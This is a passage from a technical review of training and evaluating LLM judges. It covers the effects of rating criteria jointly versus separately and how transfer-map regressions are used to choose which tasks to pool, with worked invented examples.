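Switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the call did, but the improvements and new errors mostly canceled out. Repeating the call would probably have produced about half of the changes anyway. The two modes were also run eight days apart, so model updates could explain some of the rest. On ELLIPSE, all three judges scored the essays lower than human raters did. Joint calls raised GPT-5.6 Luna's scores, so more of them agreed with the human ones.

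The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the criteria within a prompt for six judges, scores shifted significantly in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points.

Weaker judges may have more trouble with joint calls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that joint calls lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. A judge with 3 billion parameters became more lenient, especially toward criteria early in the list, while one with 20 billion changed much less. When these judges supplied the reward for training chatbots, separate calls produced the better chatbot in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Size doesn't explain everything, since separate calls with rationales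 hurt even the strongest judges in *PRIMEAPE*. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older but large model, did worse at judging answers about images when it considered several criteria at once. It also tended to prefer the same answer on all of them.

The type of reference label may matter as much as the judge. *PRIMEAPE* compares judges with people who considered all the criteria together, while SARA treats the judge's own one-criterion verdicts as correct. A direct test would have some people rate one criterion each and others rate all of them, then compare the judge's one-criterion and all-criteria verdicts with both sets of labels.

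### What this means for experiments on pooled training

If a pooled judge rates several criteria in one answer and its specialists rate one each, the difference in accuracy has two parts:

A_joint − A_specialist = (A_separate − A_specialist) + (A_joint − A_separate)

Here A_joint is the pooled judge's accuracy on one criterion when it rates all the criteria in one call, and A_separate is its accuracy when it rates that criterion alone. Only the first part is transfer from training. Suppose the specialist scores 80%, and the pooled judge scores 79% in separate calls and 76% in joint ones. Negative transfer then accounts for one point of the four-point loss, and rating all the criteria together accounts for the other three. The second part can also be positive and hide damage from training. Developers can measure both parts without more training by running the pooled judge both ways, although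 a judge trained on only one format may do badly in the other.

This problem doesn't affect the losses in HEAP or UniEval, where the judge receives one criterion at a time. It does affect Do and colleagues' essay judge, which writes all its scores in one answer. That judge's small lead over the specialists depended mostly on the order of the scores, so the lead may come more from the answer's format than from shared training.

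## Choosing which tasks to pool: measured maps of transfer

A developer who suspects that some tasks will harm a judge must decide which to leave out, and each additional candidate task doubles the number of possible combinations. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) use a limited number of training runs to estimate which tasks help a given target. They experiment with instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, on scientific text. None of their models is a judge, but one of the tasks, writing critiques of a study's methods, is related to judging.

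### Eight tasks from one set of papers

Siboni and Rostami used GPT-5-mini to write eight types of question from passages in 110 papers on how the brain controls movement. Four types have short, fixed answers: gap-filling, matching terms to definitions, and multiple choice with one or several correct options. The other four require the model to write definitions, causal explanations, critiques of methods, or answers to multi-hop questions, which combine two pieces of evidence. Because all eight types draw on the same papers, they differ mainly in what the model has to do.

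In each run, a model trains on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks, called sources. The target task is used only for testing. Seven sources allow 127 mixtures. The study includes 751 training runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on a Mistral model with 24 billion. On the largest Qwen model, the estimates for each main target come from 53 mixtures.

A program marks a written answer correct if its meaning, as measured by another model, is close enough to that of a reference answer. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference answers, so accuracy here means agreement with them.

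### One number for each source

The estimates come from an additive model:

y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ β_S z_S

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on target T after training on mixture M, and μ_T is a constant. The indicator z_S is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_S is the change in accuracy from adding source S while the total stays at 6,000 examples. A regression on the completed runs estimates the coefficients, and the transfer map is the table of these coefficients for every source and target.

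In an invented example, a target has a constant of 20% and four possible sources:

| Source | Coefficient | Compared with an average source |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +6 | +4 |
| Explanations | +4 | +2 |
| Gap-filling | +1 | −1 |
| Critiques | −3 | −5 |

The predicted accuracy for all four sources is 20 + 6 + 4 + 1 − 3 = 28%. The selection rule keeps only the sources with positive coefficients, which raises the prediction to 31%. Gap-filling stays in the mixture even though it helps less than the average source. Like the last column, the published map gives each source's effect as the change from replacing an average source with it.

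### Help in one direction and harm in the other

Transfer is directed if the effect of task A on task B differs from the effect of B on A. These are some of the effects for the largest Qwen model, in percentage points:

| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Explanations | Critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Definitions | Explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |
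| Multi-hop questions | Explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |

The two directions of transfer differed by more than chance would explain in 14 of the 28 task pairs. In three pairs (the first three rows), transfer clearly helped in one direction and clearly hurt in the other. The Mistral model had four such pairs. UniEval's specialists, each trained on one criterion, also transferred unevenly between criteria, but the map estimates each source's effect within a mixture.

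### Testing the chosen mixtures

Siboni and Rostami recorded the map's predictions before training the models that would test them. The table shows the predicted and actual gains of the chosen mixture over an equal mixture of all seven sources, averaged over three runs:

| Target | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, actual | Mistral, predicted | Mistral, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +2.64 | −0.90 | +3.79 | +2.49 |
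| Multi-hop questions | +9.92 | +11.89 | +14.86 | +13.76 |
| Critiques | +3.53 | +7.96 | +4.95 | +8.56 |

With two further tests on a second set of papers, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for predicting no change.

On multi-hop questions, the Qwen model scored 20% before training, 22% after training on the equal mixture and 34% after training on the chosen one. Most of this improvement came from leaving out the critiques, since a mixture of the other six sources reached 32%. Dropping the critiques raised each remaining source from 857 examples to 1,000. That seems too small a change to explain a gain of 10 points, so the critiques themselves were probably harmful, though Siboni and Rostami don't know why.

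The gains on critiques are less certain because the format of the answers also changed. After training on the equal mixture, 94.4% of the Mistral model's critiques had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% after training on the chosen mixture. Among one-sentence answers, the 8.56-point gain disappeared, although the model gave few such answers after training on the equal mixture. The multi-hop gains barely changed under the same restriction.

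Siboni and Rostami also tried a simpler method, training on only the best single source for each target, and it did about as well on the target as the map's mixture. Finding that source takes seven runs. In the six comparisons on the first set of papers, the single-source models scored 0.3 points higher on average, but each comparison used one run per method, and three of the single-source models produced some faulty output. On the other tasks, the map's mixtures scored 2.7 points higher than the single-source models on average across both sets of papers, but still 2.4 points lower than the equal mixture.

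### Fewer runs, other models and other texts

A transfer map can be useful without runs on all 53 mixtures. In a retrospective test on the largest Qwen model, choices based on the full set of runs gained 5.03 points over the broadest available mixture, and choices based on 24 random runs gained 4.83. At that model size, 24 runs take about 22 hours on one high-end GPU.

The maps for the four smaller Qwen models correlated with the largest model's map at 0.76 to 0.92. Mixtures chosen with the largest model beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models, by 4.4 points on average. A developer would rather measure on a small model and then train a large one. The similarity of the maps suggests that this could work, but Siboni and Rostami tested only the reverse.

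The map carried over less well to a second set of texts, abstracts about cancer treatment. For the same Qwen model, the maps from the two sets had a correlation of 0.55. The second set also had less training data and about a tenth as many test items, so noise as well as the change of subject may have lowered the agreement.

The map was also a poor guide to the order of training. Siboni and Rostami trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sources, one after the other, using the same examples in both orders. Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.55 points higher when definitions came after critiques than when they came before. This is cleaner evidence than UniEval's that order can matter, because only the order changed. Putting the more helpful source last was expected to help, but it clearly did so in only one of five pairs of sources, and another pair showed the reverse.

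### Why adding tasks can seem to help

Evidence that accuracy rises with the number of tasks is a common reason to train on all of them. In the invented example, the average predicted accuracy over all mixtures of each size is:

| Number of sources | Average accuracy | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 26 | 31 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |

The average coefficient is +2, so each added source raises accuracy by 2 points on average. But adding critiques to the best three sources lowers accuracy by 3 points.

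More data of this kind can't separate a benefit of variety from the effects of the individual tasks. The number of sources in a mixture, d, is the sum of the indicators z_S. Suppose the model also includes a term γd for the benefit of having more sources. Adding any amount c to γ and subtracting c from every β_S leaves all the predictions unchanged:

Σ (β_S − c) z_S + (γ + c) d = Σ β_S z_S + γd

A rise in accuracy with the number of tasks therefore shows only that added tasks help on average. On the largest Qwen model, the identity of the sources explained 77% of the variation in a target's accuracy across held-out mixtures, and the number of sources explained 11%. Likewise, if a judge improves as its pool grows from 10 tasks to 100, some of the added tasks may still be harmful.

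### Predicting negative transfer with the target in the pool

Siboni and Rostami leave the target out, which suits a developer who has no training labels for it. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, had earlier used a similar regression for targets with labels. A surrogate model is a cheap formula that stands in for an expensive experiment, here a full training run. The method has four steps:

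1. Choose random subsets of the source tasks, for example five at a time.
2. Train a model on each subset together with the target, and measure its loss on the target.
3. Fit a linear formula that gives each source a score, so that the sum of the scores predicts the loss.
4. Keep the sources whose scores fall below a threshold chosen on validation data.

A subset is predicted to cause negative transfer, in the sense used for judges, when its predicted loss is higher than the loss of a model trained on the target alone. These predictions averaged an F1 of about 0.8 across ten targets. Li and colleagues also tested the selection method on five language tasks, each with 24 candidate sources. It beat both single-task training and training on all tasks by more than 5 points on average, and it usually kept only three or four sources.

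### Why similarity is a poor substitute

Picking sources that resemble the target requires no trial runs. Siboni and Rostami tested this by choosing the sources whose questions and answers were closest in meaning to the target's. With the same number of sources, this method scored 3.1 to 9.7 points lower than the map's mixture on multi-hop questions and critiques. When it chose five sources for multi-hop questions, it included the critiques and scored 12.9 points lower on Qwen and 15.9 lower on Mistral. A similarity score has the same value in both directions, so it can't represent a pair of tasks in which one helps the other but is harmed by it. Mehri and Shwartz's hand-picked groups of HEAP tasks, based on a similar idea, had mixed results.

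Features unrelated to a task's subject can also affect transfer. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset at a time. Training on code raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on arithmetic raised it only to 13.4%. They suggest that answer length matters, since the code examples were closer in length to the mathematics solutions.

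Label balance had an even larger effect. When Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative examples in a set of product reviews from about 20% to 50%, accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. Judge datasets often differ in label balance too, so two sets of safety ratings could transfer differently even with identical criteria.

### The cost for twenty-two evaluation tasks

In a map for HEAP, each target would have 21 possible sources, which can be mixed in more than two million ways. Li and colleagues found that eight runs per source were enough. At that rate, one target would take 168 runs, and mapping all 22 targets separately would take 3,696.

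Leaving the target out makes it easier to share runs, because each run can test every task absent from its mixture. Siboni and Rostami used 24 runs to estimate eight numbers (a constant and seven coefficients), or three runs per number. At the same ratio, estimating 22 numbers per target would require 66 runs. If each mixture contained half the tasks, each target would be absent from about 66 of 132 runs. At the speed of their largest Qwen model, 132 runs would take about 120 hours on one processor, and a model as small as HEAP's would take far less time. This estimate is an extrapolation, since neither method has results for evaluation tasks.

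A shortage of test labels would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Siboni and Rostami had about 2,000 test items for each main target, while the smallest HEAP tasks have 60 or fewer test pairs. In the retrospective test, the map's choices were no better than the broadest mixture on the cancer abstracts, which had about a tenth as many items as the first set.

Estimates based on gradients could further reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts the results of joint training from the base model's gradients, with errors below 5% and 105 times less computation than actual training. Even an error of that size could hide a small transfer effect. In the paper's tests on 45 pairs of tasks, joint training did worse than separate training for 20 pairs with full fine-tuning and for 27 when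 only LoRA adapters were trained. Since many developers train judges with LoRA, a map made with full fine-tuning might understate the harm to those judges.

### Partial maps for judges

No published study appears to have fitted such a map to mixtures of evaluation tasks. FLAMe's tail-patch runs come close, but they test one task at a time.

Other experiments have tested judges across datasets without using the results to choose a pool. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, 2023) trained a reward model on each of five preference datasets and tested it on the others. They found that training on one dataset could lower accuracy on another. To address this, they kept all five and adjusted the weight given to each during training.

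Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did the same with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, testing each reward model only on datasets about the same aim. They trained most of the reward models on a weaker model's labels and some on the original labels. Their figures imply that a reward model trained on another dataset's original labels was about 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the target dataset's own. Sharing a broad criterion such as helpfulness was therefore not enough for full transfer. These results don't show whether adding the other dataset to the target's own labels would help, which is what a developer choosing a pool needs to know.
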